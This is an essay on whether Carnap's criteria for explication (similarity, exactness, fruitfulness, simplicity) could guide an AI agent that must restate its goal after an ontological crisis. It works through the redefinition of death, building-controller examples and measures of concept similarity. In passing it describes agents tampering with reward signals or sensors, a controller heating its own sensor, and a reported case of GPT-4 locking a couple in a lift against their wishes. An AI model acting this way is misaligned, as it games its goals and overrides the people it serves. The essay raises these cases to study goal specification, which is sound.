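# Can Carnap's criteria for explication guide an AI that must restate its goals in a new world model?

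## Goals, world models and Carnap's method of explication

An agent faces an ontological crisis when the meaning of its goal depends on a world model it has given up. The problem comes from the theory of artificial agents, but scientists have long had to solve a similar one whenever a new theory undermined an old concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) described how they do it. In the procedure he called explication, they replace an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purposes. He gave four criteria for judging the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap had human scientists in mind. Whether an artificial agent could use his criteria to restate its goal depends first on how a goal loses its meaning when the world model changes.

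### How a goal depends on a world model

An agent is a person or thing that acts to reach a goal. It predicts the results of its actions with a world model, or ontology, which is the set of things, properties and laws it uses to represent the world. A chess program's ontology consists of pieces, squares and legal moves, and its programmers have to state its goal in those terms. The usual way to state a goal is with a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. The chess program's utility function might assign 1 to every position in which it has checkmated its opponent and 0 to every other position.

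Unlike the chess program, more capable agents will need new ontologies, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what then happens to their goals. A programmer can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology she understands, which normally includes one she designed but perhaps not one the agent learned from experience. But an agent that can never revise its ontology will not be very powerful. Suppose an agent starts with an ontology O₀ that its programmers understand and a utility function *U* over the states of O₀, and later comes to believe that another ontology, O₁, is more accurate. It now predicts outcomes as states of O₁, to which *U* assigns no numbers. The agent can still forecast the results of its actions, probably better than before, but it cannot rank those results, so it has no basis for a plan until it has a version of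 *U* for O₁.

The paper's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to maintain a particular temperature in some region of space. The utility of a state depends on the temperature, which in turn depends on how the atoms move. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms with a definite position and velocity are no longer among the basic entities of its theory, and its new ontology may not refer to them at all. Without them, the agent's definition of temperature fails, and so does its utility function, although the region itself has not changed.

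One way to avoid the difficulty is to define the goal over the agent's percepts, the inputs it receives, because that part of its ontology survives every change of theory. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, works like this and tries to maximize the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the outside world, for which any reward signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may try to manipulate the machinery that produces the signal. If one accepts these objections, the goal has to refer to things in the world, and the agent must again restate it when its ontology changes.

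People go through ontological crises too. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Aims that came from the old view of life may suddenly make no sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new one. The entry lists several possible outcomes for an artificial agent. The agent may become unable to function in the world at all, which would make it harmless. It may keep pursuing its old goal in a world that the goal no longer fits. Or it may restate the goal in a harmful way that nobody notices until something goes wrong. The entry is a short reference page and does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

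The temperature example may not deserve the word "crisis", because physicists went through the same change and still talk about temperature. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept kept its identity and meaning through two quite radical changes in the surrounding theory, even though those changes allowed new definitions and revealed new fundamental characteristics of temperature. He acknowledges that others with different philosophical views have read this kind of case very differently. If Norsen is right, a good restatement of the agent's goal existed, and the agent's difficulty would be finding it and recognizing it among the alternatives.

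There are often many ways to redefine a concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. Model splintering happens when those features stop occurring together, in a finer model or a new situation, so that the concept no longer applies as well. The paper's example is death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain used to go together, so people could define death by the stopped heart, which was clear and easy to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medicine now generally uses brain death instead, and would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to reconstruct brains.

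In the case of death the world changed, whereas in the temperature example only the agent's model of the world did. Both changes affect a goal in much the same way, since a rule that relied on several things always occurring together gives no guidance once they occur separately. Franklin and colleagues call this value splintering when the splintered concept is part of a goal. They imagine an AI system that must minimize atmospheric CO2 as measured by a network of sensors. While the sensors work, the system can get a low reading only by lowering CO2. If it learns to interfere with the sensors, it can get a low reading without lowering CO2.

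De Blanc proposed a procedure, which he called ad hoc, that searches for the best translation map, a function from states of the new model to states of the old one. He also suggested that researchers study how people reinterpret their values in a new ontology. Carnap had studied a related question about sixty years earlier, but about scientific concepts rather than values.

### Explication in two steps

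Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech version of the opening chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), calls the old, inexact concept the explicandum and the new concept that is to replace it the explicatum. He points out that in other problems, such as finding the product of 3 and 5 or what happens when an electric current passes through water, the question can be as exact as the answer. A problem of explication calls for an exact solution but starts from something inexact, since otherwise nobody would need the explication. Carnap concludes that we can ask whether an explicatum is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

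Carnap thought the wording of the problem matters. He complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and try to answer before checking that the term is clear enough to work with. His first step is therefore to clarify the explicandum with some informal explanation and examples of uses to include and exclude. One might explain, for instance, that "salt" means table salt and not the chemist's much wider class, or that "true" is meant as people apply it to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend" or "a true democracy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, describes this step as singling out the context and purpose of the explication, because one word can serve several purposes that call for separate treatment.

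Carnap also gives a test for whether the clarification has succeeded. One person practically understands what another means by a term, in contexts of a certain kind, if they can correctly predict how the other will interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. Applying the test means counting correct predictions about cases to which the old concept definitely did or did not apply, which we can call clear cases. It requires no definition and no agreement on hard cases.

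The second step is to specify the explicatum by stating the rules for its use, for instance in a definition. The explicatum for kitchen salt can be "sodium chloride", and the explicatum for "true" can be the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for sentences of formal languages.

### The four criteria and their ranking

In Carnap's chapter a good explicatum meets four requirements to a sufficient degree:

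1. Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum. Carnap does not ask for close similarity and allows considerable differences.
2. Exactness: the explicatum has explicit rules of use, in a form exact enough to give it a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: the explicatum supports many general statements. These are empirical laws if the concept is empirical, and theorems if it is logical.
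4. Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Only simplicity has a firm place in this ranking, and it comes last. Carnap measures it first by the form of the definition and then by the form of the laws in which the concept occurs. He uses it only to choose between candidates that do about equally well otherwise, because scientists have introduced many complicated concepts that turned out to be very useful. He gives no weights for the other three criteria, so even a reader who accepts all four has no formula for trading one against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1963 remark in which he calls greater precision "the only essential requirement", which is hard to reconcile with his 1950 examples, where he chooses between concepts mainly by their fruitfulness. It also reads the criteria as an incomplete list of desiderata, not as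 necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers have also criticized the criteria themselves.

Carnap's example of trading similarity for fruitfulness is the word "fish". In its prescientific sense, he says, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who applied it to whales and seals were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap labels "piscis" and which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. He insists that the zoologists did not refute the belief that whales are fish. They changed the rules of the language, though factual discoveries gave them the motive. They could instead have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was much more similar to the old one. They preferred "piscis", despite the large loss of similarity, because the animals it covers have far more properties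 in common than animals that merely live in water. Zoologists can therefore state more general truths about them, which makes the concept more fruitful.

Carnap's other main example is the move from "warm" to "temperature". Everyday language first sorts things into warm and cold, then compares them using "warmer". Science adds temperature, a quantity that assigns a number to every body. Carnap treats temperature as an explicatum for "warmer". For the two to be similar, he says, x must have a higher temperature than y in most cases in which x feels warmer to the skin than y. But someone who enters a moderately heated room first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside will find it warmer the second time, even though the thermometer shows the same temperature or a slightly lower one. People have become used to letting the scientific concept overrule the sensation, so instead of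 rejecting the thermometer, they now say that the room only seemed warmer.

Carnap also does not require the converse, that things which feel equally warm have the same temperature. One could define temperature to ignore differences too small to feel. That concept would match the explicandum more closely, but it would make both measurement and the laws much more awkward. Carnap ultimately justifies temperature by the number of important laws in which it occurs. Exact rules of measurement do not guarantee that a concept will occur in such laws. Psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it after finding no laws connecting it with anything else.

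### Adequacy as an external question

Carnap distinguished between questions internal to a linguistic framework, which its own rules and evidence can answer, and external questions about whether to adopt the framework at all. Stein (1992), in *Was Carnap Entirely Wrong, After All?*, applied the distinction to explication. The explicatum is an exact concept in a formalized framework, while the explicandum, if there is one, belongs to a way of talking outside it. Any question about the relation between them is therefore external, so no proof or measurement inside the framework can settle whether the explicatum does the job there that the explicandum did before.

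External questions can still have better and worse answers. Stein attended a 1951 colloquium in Chicago at which Carnap and the philosopher W. V. Quine disagreed over the value of formalized languages for science. As Stein remembers it, Carnap said that they disagreed only about which course would prove most fruitful, not about any matter of fact, and that a kind of rational resolution was still possible. Carnap said both programmes should go ahead, and if he and Quine could live for two hundred years, they could agree at the end on which had been more successful. Settling the question this way requires a long trial and people who can compare the results from outside both languages.

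A concept can also have several good explicata at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two that Carnap gave for the scientific claim that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. E absolutely confirms H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds a fixed threshold. E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H beforehand. If the threshold is 90% and E raises the probability of H from 1% to 20%, then E confirms H incrementally but not absolutely. Both definitions are exact and fit a good deal of ordinary usage, but anyone who treats them as the same can derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap himself failed to distinguish them properly in parts of his first edition.

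On Stein's reading of Carnap, the clarity and utility of the new concept matter most in the end, and its relation to an earlier, vaguer usage is "distinctly a secondary matter". That view is reasonable for a logician or a zoologist, but it is much harder to accept when the vague concept is somebody's wish, because the earlier usage is then the only record of what the person wanted.

### A building controller that learns physics

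In an imaginary case, a controller runs the heating of a building, and the owners have told it to keep a certain room warm for the people who use it. In its first world model, the room is either warm or cold, and the controller tells which from the reading of a sensor on the wall. There is no difference in this model between a high reading, warm air and comfortable people, and the three did occur together on nearly all the days when the owners were content.

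Then the controller learns enough physics to tell them apart. In its new model the sensor is a small object with its own temperature, air temperature varies from place to place, and people lose heat to cold walls and draughts as well as to still air. The old word "warm" could now be replaced by any of three quantities: the sensor reading, the mean air temperature of the room, or an index of the occupants' thermal comfort, which uses the air, the surrounding surfaces, the humidity and their clothing to estimate how warm people feel. Sunlight on the sensor can raise the reading in a cold room, and people next to a large window in winter may shiver although the air is warm on average. This problem is milder than that of the agent whose ontology no longer contained atoms, since all three quantities exist in the new model, but the controller still has to choose one.

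Carnap's criteria help the controller less than one might hope. All three candidates agree with the old use of "warm" in most past cases, which is all that similarity requires, and all three have explicit rules of use. The mean air temperature is fruitful in that it occurs in the laws of heat flow, but the comfort index may better predict when people will open a window or fetch a jumper. The sensor reading is the simplest. Carnap's own treatment of the heated room, in which the thermometer takes precedence over how warm the room feels, favours the air temperature. That is plainly correct for a physicist, but the occupants may have cared only about how the room felt. Whether the owners wanted physics or comfort has to be settled in clarifying the explicandum, before the four criteria are applied. Stein's point therefore applies to the controller, whose improved physics predicts all three quantities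 but has no law about which of them the owners meant.

One open question is whether an AI could compute Carnap's criteria. To check that a new concept can be used in "most cases" where the old one was, it would need a list of cases and a way to count them. To judge fruitfulness, it would need a measure of how many laws a concept supports and how much each law matters. It would also need a rule for trading the criteria off against each other, which Carnap left to the judgement of scientists.

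Carnap's criteria may be unsafe when the agent applying them will also pursue the result. The controller will try to bring about whichever version of "warm" it adopts, and the versions differ in attainability, meaning how likely the agent is to satisfy them with the means it has. It can secure a high sensor reading by heating the sensor, but making a roomful of people with different clothes and habits comfortable is much harder. Carnap did not discuss attainability and did not need to, because a zoologist who defines "fish" is not also trying to bring about whatever meets the definition.

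## What happened when people redefined concepts by these criteria

The redefinitions of "fish" and death are evidence of how much Carnap's four criteria can settle. Zoologists had little to gain from how they redefined "fish", but doctors and legislators have had a stake in how they define death. Philosophers have also disputed the criteria themselves, mostly similarity and fruitfulness.

### Similarity against fruitfulness

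Similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A new concept that agreed with the old one in every case would teach us little, and zoologists gained from "piscis" because they left out the whales and seals. Österblom's doctoral thesis *Broadening Explication* (2025) discusses a reading of Carnap on which a concept is fruitful if it lets people reach results that they could not have reached with the old one, or only with much more difficulty. On that reading, some mismatch is part of the goal of explication. But if the mismatch is too large, the new concept is about something else and no longer replaces the old one. Some philosophers regard this as a paradox. Carnap avoided it by asking only for rough similarity, which leaves open how rough it may be.

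The losses can add up when people explicate a concept several times. In the debates of Plato's Academy, a speaker could argue by induction, analogy or example. Aristotle then defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what the speakers have granted, which excluded all three. The formal system in his *Prior Analytics* was even narrower, since it covered only arguments with two premises and a conclusion, built from four forms of sentence such as "All A is B". Each step made the concept more exact and kept a good deal of the previous one, but the final system excluded much of what the debaters had counted as argument. An agent that changed its ontology several times could lose its original goal in the same way, without making any single large change.

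### Similarity depends on the purpose

Carnap's similarity criterion requires a new concept to work in "most cases" where the old one was used. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, considers this phrase misleading because the concept has to work in the relevant cases, however many there are, and the purpose of the explication determines which cases are relevant. His example is the biological definition of "berry", which excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. The definition suits a botanist, but a cook who adopted it would no longer be talking about what cooks call berries. Someone therefore has to say what the concept is for before anyone can judge whether the new definition is similar enough.

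Brun argues that we cannot, in general, measure the similarity of two concepts by listing the things to which each applies and checking how far the lists overlap. For example, mathematicians have defined the number two as a set in more than one way. Ernst Zermelo used {{Ø}}, which has one member, and John von Neumann used {Ø, {Ø}}, which has two. Because these sets are different, at least one of them is not what people had always meant by "two", yet both can serve as the number two in arithmetic. Brun concludes that a statement of similarity has to name the contexts in which the new concept must be able to replace the old one, and the functions it must perform there.

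He turns this into a recipe with four steps: identify the task, write down the conditions the new concept must meet, introduce the concept, and assess it against the conditions. He illustrates the recipe with mineralogists' Mohs hardness scale, on which one mineral is harder than another if it leaves a visible scratch on the other. Under the conditions, diamond must be harder than most other minerals, talc must not count as hard, and the relation must be transitive, so that if x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x is harder than z. Some conditions can be absolute, so a definition that made diamonds soft would have failed whatever its other merits.

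The scratch test meets the conditions well, although a few minerals are easier to scratch on some faces than on others. But Brun argues that nobody can carry out the assessment mechanically. Simplicity and several other criteria have no exact definition, no procedure measures how well a concept meets them, and any exact weights would usually be arbitrary. If he is right, a machine could check the absolute conditions on its own but would need someone's judgement for the rest.

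### Österblom's revision of the criteria

Österblom collects several objections to Carnap's idea that a concept is fruitful if it supports many universal statements. One is that Carnap does not require the statements to be true, but Österblom considers this a minor problem because nobody can know, when introducing a concept, which laws will survive testing. A more serious objection is that many useful concepts support few or no exceptionless laws. For example, the concepts of ethnic and vocational groups let social scientists make many predictions that are only probably right. Carnap also believed that every explanation requires a law. Many philosophers now deny this, and if they are right, a concept that yields more laws need not yield more explanations.

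The objection most relevant to an agent's goal is that Carnap's test of fruitfulness does not cover concepts like "fair" or "harmful", which people use to judge things as well as to describe them. This is because Carnap sorted concepts into logical and empirical ones and held that the statements of normative ethics have no theoretical content.

Two replacements make fruitfulness depend on the inquiry. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that a fruitful concept helps to answer significant questions, and Mark Pinder that it helps people progress towards relevant theoretical goals, which on his view are the goals of whoever is doing the explicating. Österblom objects that such standards give no instructions for building a concept, and he makes a similar complaint about measuring fruitfulness by new knowledge, which people can judge only in the long run. He prefers one general list. Two of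 his criteria define what an explication is: the new concept must be similar enough to serve similar purposes, and it must have explicit rules of use. The other five make an explication better:

- Sharpness: the new concept has no more borderline cases than the old one, and preferably fewer.
- Connectedness: it has links to other relevant concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to formulate generalizations and lawlike statements, or to connect with established theories.
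- Intersubjectivity: different people apply it in the same way, and one person applies it consistently over time.
- Simplicity: it has few dimensions.

Österblom's dispute with Brun is narrow, because neither philosopher offers a ranking of the criteria that holds for every purpose. Österblom insists that each criterion always carries some weight, but he lets the weights vary with the purpose of the explication. He also discusses concepts that express a value, such as health, which is good for the person who has it. He thinks an explication of health should presumably preserve this if it is central to why people care about the concept. He treats this as a matter of similarity, so a concept could support many laws and still be a poor replacement.

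### How ventilators split the concept of death

Like heart surgery, mechanical ventilators separated the signs of death. A ventilator could supply oxygen to a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and the heart, which generates its own beat, could continue beating for days or longer.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, described a patient who does not respond even to intensely painful stimuli, does not move or breathe unaided, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs.

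The committee gave two reasons for the change. First, resuscitation sometimes only partly succeeded, leaving a patient with a beating heart and an irreversibly damaged brain. This burdened the patient, the family, the hospital and others who needed the bed. Second, obsolete criteria for death could lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier.

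The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the US states, approved the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980, and a presidential commission on medical ethics recommended it in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversible loss either of circulatory and respiratory functions or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The presidential commission argued that both criteria identify the same kind of death, in which the organism stops working as an integrated whole. It reasoned that the brain is essential to this integration and that a ventilator hides the loss of it.

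Critics have attacked the act from both sides. Hannon (2022), in *Stanford biomedical ethicists among panelists updating law on definition of death*, reports that the phrase "all functions" does not fit what doctors do. In some patients who will never regain consciousness or breathe unaided, the hypothalamus, a small part of the brain, still controls the release of hormones that regulate body fluids. Neurologists do not regard this as a sign of life, but on a literal reading of the act these patients are not dead. In 2022 a group of experts that included David Magnus, the director of Stanford's bioethics centre, proposed that the test should instead be brain injury that permanently removes the capacity for consciousness, unaided breathing and brain stem reflexes.

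Others think that a patient with a beating heart is alive. In his polemic *NO ONE IS SAFE FROM BEING MADE BRAIN DEAD*, the physician Byrne (2021) wants the law to forbid a declaration of death until the circulatory system, the respiratory system and the entire brain have all been destroyed. Byrne is a campaigner, so his account needs caution, but he describes a relevant case in Nevada. The state's supreme court doubted that the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology measured what the statute required, and sent the case back to a lower court. By his account, legislators then closed the gap between the definition and the test by amending the statute to make those guidelines the standard.

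The Uniform Law Commission appointed a committee to draft the national revision, but the committee had not reached a consensus by mid-2023, according to *The committee in charge of the legal definition of 'brain death'*, a LifeSite opinion piece by a group that opposed looser criteria. Commissioners had to choose between the existing act and a draft based on permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. The draft let patients record an objection in advance. The commission paused the project that autumn without agreeing on a text, so the 1980 wording stayed in place.

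### The criteria applied to death

The candidates give different answers for two patients on ventilators, one who has lost all brain function and one who has lost all of it except hormone control.

| Definition of death | No brain function at all | Only hormone control remains |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and lungs: circulation and breathing have stopped for good | Alive | Alive |
| Whole brain: the brain clause of the 1980 act | Dead | Alive |
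| Consciousness, breathing and reflexes: the 2022 proposal | Dead | Dead |
| Destruction of all three systems: Byrne | Alive | Alive |

Carnap's similarity criterion cannot decide between the four definitions of death. They agree on clear cases, such as a healthy person and a skeleton, and none of them counts a patient as dead because surgeons have stopped the heart for an hour. They disagree about a warm body with a pulse and a dead brain, a case for which the old concept had no settled use. A supporter of the heart-and-lung definition can point out that people have always taken a pulse as a sign of life. The presidential commission could reply that the pulse was only ever a sign that the organism was working as a whole. Both sides claim to preserve the old meaning but disagree about which part of it was relevant, so in Brun's terms they have not agreed on the task.

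Exactness is a better guide, and it favours the 2022 proposal. Doctors can test for consciousness, breathing and reflexes at the bedside, but they have no practical way to check every function of the entire brain. Yet a rule can be exact and still arbitrary. Denver7's *New organ donation rules create standardized nationwide process* reports that new national guidelines for donation after the heart stops require a wait of at least five minutes between declaring death and recovering organs. Every hospital can apply that rule in the same way, but a minimum of three or ten minutes would have been equally exact.

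Fruitfulness, as Carnap defined it, gives strong support to a concept based on the brain, because the concept supports the important generalization that patients who meet the criteria do not wake up or breathe again. But the generalization is just as true and useful if doctors call the condition "irreversible coma", as the Harvard committee did in the title of its report. Fruitfulness is therefore a reason to have the concept and to diagnose patients with it, but not to apply to those patients everything that follows from the word "dead", such as that doctors may stop treatment without consent, that the spouse is widowed, and that surgeons may remove the heart.

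A doctor who wants to predict recovery has good grounds to prefer the brain-based concept of death, and the criteria can rank the candidates for that purpose, but not for a family that regards a beating heart as life. The family may accept the whole prognosis and still object, because they value something other than the chance of recovery. The drafting committee in effect admitted that better science would not remove this disagreement when it proposed an opt-out.

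Simplicity played no visible part in the change. The heart-and-lung definition is simpler than the act's, which adds an alternative condition, but nobody seems to have thought this a reason to keep the simpler one.

### How far convenience influenced the choice

The Harvard committee's mention of organs does not show that its definition was wrong. Ventilators had created patients for whom the old concept gave no clear answer, which was reason to revise it. The act has also worked tolerably well. Magnus, who wants to change it, told Hannon that it had for the most part successfully guided every state for forty years. Defining death as permanent loss of consciousness alone would have suited organ supply better, because it would have included patients in a permanent vegetative state, who breathe without a machine. Neither the committee nor the drafters of the act adopted that definition, which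 suggests that organ supply was not their only consideration.

The charge of convenience still has some force, because the committee's two reasons support different remedies. Doctors could have relieved the burden on families and hospitals by withdrawing the ventilator from a living patient, which is now common practice. But surgeons could not take a heart from someone who was still alive, so the need for organs explains better than the burden of care why the committee changed the meaning of "death" and not just the rules for ending treatment. Convenience probably influenced which concept people revised and when, but the evidence that it determined which definition they chose is weaker.

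The same pressure has since reached the older half of the definition. The share of deceased donors in the United States who were declared dead by the circulatory criterion rose from 2% in 2000 to 49% in 2025, according to NYU Langone Health's *More Organ Donations Now Come from People Who Die After Their Heart* (2026). The release attributes part of the growth to new tools, one of which temporarily restores blood flow to the organs after the heart has stopped. That technique is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "irreversible" loss of circulation. The 2023 draft replaced "irreversible" with "permanent". Doctors usually take "permanent" to mean that circulation will not restart by itself and that nobody will try to restart it, a condition patients can meet sooner.

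American hospitals have relied on a safeguard that does not involve the definition. The team that recovers organs could not speak to a family until the family had decided to end life support, so that nobody with an interest in the organs could influence the decision. NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026) reports that the board of the national transplant network voted in August 2026 to relax this rule from November. Officials expect the new guidelines as a whole to prevent errors, which have included taking living patients to the operating room for organ removal. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and critics fear that families will be subtly pressured to end care. The building controller has no such separation, because it both defines "warm" and pursues it.

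## Attempts to measure similarity, exactness and fruitfulness

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate how well a new concept meets Carnap's criteria. The building controller could use them to compare its three versions of "warm" without asking anyone, if it had the necessary data. Brun doubted that a machine could carry out the whole assessment, and the proposals largely support his doubt, because people usually have to make several choices before a program can do the arithmetic.

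### Similarity as agreement about cases

The simplest way to measure similarity is to list clear cases of the old concept and have a program check how often the new concept gives the same answer. In 1967 the philosopher J. F. Hanna proposed a strict standard, under which the new concept must agree with the old one in every clear case and may only settle the borderline ones. As De Benedetto (2020) points out in *Explicating ‘Explication’ via Conceptual Spaces*, Carnap's own example of "fish" fails this test, since whales were clear cases of the old concept and zoologists excluded them from the new one. Quine's looser standard requires agreement only in favoured contexts, so someone has to specify those contexts.

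The list of clear cases can come from a survey. Joshua Shepherd and James Justus argued in 2015 that experimental philosophy, which studies concepts by asking people how they would apply them, could help clarify the explicandum. Jonah Schupbach proposed also using such experiments to test how closely the explicatum matches people's judgements. His proposal is partly a reply to the old objection that explication just changes the subject, since researchers could use the results to measure how far the subject has changed.

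A survey might not lead the controller to the right version of "warm". Suppose the occupants give a clear answer on 100 days. On five of them the air is warm on average but people feel cold beside the window, and the sensor, which hangs near the window, correctly reads low. On two other days the sun heats the sensor while the room is cold. The sensor reading then agrees with the occupants on 98 days, and the mean air temperature agrees with them on 95, so a program that maximized agreement would choose the sensor. Yet the two days when the sensor was wrong are the best evidence that heating the sensor would satisfy nobody. Model splintering often shows up first in rare cases like these, which have little effect on a percentage. A survey could include more of them, but only if its designer already suspected that they mattered.

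### Similarity as preserved distances

De Benedetto's own proposal is geometric and builds on the theory of conceptual spaces, which the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed to describe how people represent concepts. Each dimension of a conceptual space is a quality, such as weight or brightness. An object is a point in the space, a concept is a region or a set of regions, and objects that lie closer together are more similar. Researchers usually infer the dimensions and distances from many human similarity judgements. Some points are prototypes, the most typical examples of a concept, and any other point belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype.

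De Benedetto assumes that both concepts can be represented in conceptual spaces and that, if the spaces differ, a suitable function from the old space to the new one is already available. He also assumes that only the intrinsic relations between the two concepts count, which leaves out factors such as predictive power and the consistency of the wider theory.

Within this framework he can state Hanna's standard exactly: the function must send every clear case of the old concept to a clear case of the new one, and every clear non-case to a clear non-case. He also offers a more liberal standard, which lets individual cases change as long as the large-scale structure of the space survives. For this he borrows the mathematical idea of a quasi-isometry. Let d₁ be the distance in the old space and d₂ the distance in the new one. A function f from the old space to the new one is a quasi-isometry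 if there are constants A ≥ 1, B ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0 such that, for all points x and y of the old space,

(1/A) · d₁(x, y) − B ≤ d₂(f(x), f(y)) ≤ A · d₁(x, y) + B,

and every point of the new space lies within distance C of some f(x). The constant A limits how far f can stretch or shrink distances, and B allows a fixed error on top, which matters a lot for small distances and little for large ones. Because any two spaces of limited size satisfy the definition if the constants are big enough, De Benedetto caps them. A + B may not exceed the diameter of the larger space, meaning the greatest distance between two of its points, and C may not exceed the diameter of the new space.

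He tests this on an imaginary zoo with nine animals: a tuna, a shark, a whale, a mudskipper, a crocodile, a fire salamander, a hippo, a zebra and a lion. In the old space, an animal's position is the time it spends in water, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the new space, the distance between two animals depends on how far apart they are in a tree of biological classes, and the greatest distance is 3. The whale's distance from the zebra falls from 9 to 0, since both are mammals. With A = 2, B = 5 and C = 0, the function that sends each animal to itself passes the test.

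Unfortunately, every function between the two spaces meets both conditions. No distance in the old space exceeds 10, so with these constants the left side of the inequality is never more than 0. The right side is never less than 5, and no distance in the new space exceeds 3, so the inequality always holds. The second condition excludes nothing either, because the cap allows C to be as large as 3. Even a function that sent all nine animals to the lion would count as preserving the structure of "fish".

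The same problem affects his other example, in which a person compares ten buckets of water by touch and a thermometer then measures them on a scale from 0 to 100. There the caps exclude only functions that put two buckets that felt equally warm at opposite ends of the scale. Tighter limits would make the test more useful, and De Benedetto suggests some, such as preserving the distances among prototypes exactly. But someone has to decide how tight to make them, and Carnap left much the same decision open when he wrote "most cases".

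The function between the spaces is a bigger difficulty. It is easy to define in both examples because the same animals or buckets appear before and after. An agent whose new ontology contains no atoms has no such list of shared objects, and de Blanc tries to do without one by searching for the translation map with the least divergence between the two models. The controller has an easier task because its rooms and days remain the same, but matching up the days does not determine which new quantity it should call "warm".

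### Exactness as fewer borderline cases

In a conceptual space, a vague concept has several equally good prototypes, and the boundaries between concepts depend on which prototype is chosen for each. A point is a clear case if it falls under the same concept whichever prototypes are chosen, and borderline otherwise. De Benedetto can then define exactness in three strengths: the new concept has no borderline cases, fewer than the old one, or no more than the old one. If the two concepts have different clear cases, the comparison also needs a measure of the size of a region, and someone has to choose that measure.

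In the bucket example, the person could not tell which bucket was warmer in two of the pairs. The thermometer reads 15 and 16 degrees for one pair and 34 and 35 for the other, so "has a higher temperature than" has no borderline cases in the example. The mudskipper, a fish that can spend short periods on land, was a borderline case of "fish" but is a clear case of "piscis".

A program could easily count borderline cases once it had the spaces, but many candidates, including the controller's sensor reading, would get a perfect score.

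### Exactness as agreement between interpreters

Goals in ordinary language have no ready-made measure of the distance between them, but one can measure their exactness by giving the same rule to several interpreters and checking whether they agree. This is close to Österblom's criterion of intersubjectivity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the written principles that developers use to train AI systems. To illustrate the problem, the researchers told the language model GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple then asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe, and released them later when it judged that confinement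 was doing more harm than good.

For each scenario, He and colleagues calculate the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y and the sum runs over all possible verdicts. If five interpreters decide whether a response complies with a rule, D is 0 when they are unanimous. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two.

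The interpreters were five openly available language models, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. The rules were 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and the scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the tested scenarios. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment.

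He and colleagues then tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 scenarios. The models judged each scenario once without guidance and once under each of twelve strategies from legal interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, according to its text, or broadly, according to its purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without guidance. But how much the strategies helped varied, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

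The paper explains the improvement by saying that a smaller set of permitted strategies cannot produce more entropy than a larger one, which is not true in general. If eleven of twelve strategies lead to "complies" and one to "does not comply", the entropy is about 0.41, but keeping only the dissenting strategy and one other raises it to 1. The experiments are better evidence than this argument, though He and colleagues report that not every constraint reduced disagreement consistently.

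Their other method is to rewrite the rule. Formally, they look for the set of rules that minimizes the disagreement in the worst scenario plus a penalty for such things as the amount of edited text or the length of the result. In practice, one model judges each scenario under all twelve strategies while a program revises the wording to reduce the disagreement. They report that this also made judgements significantly more consistent. Such a procedure could help an agent that has to restate a goal, since it needs no map between ontologies and runs without human involvement.

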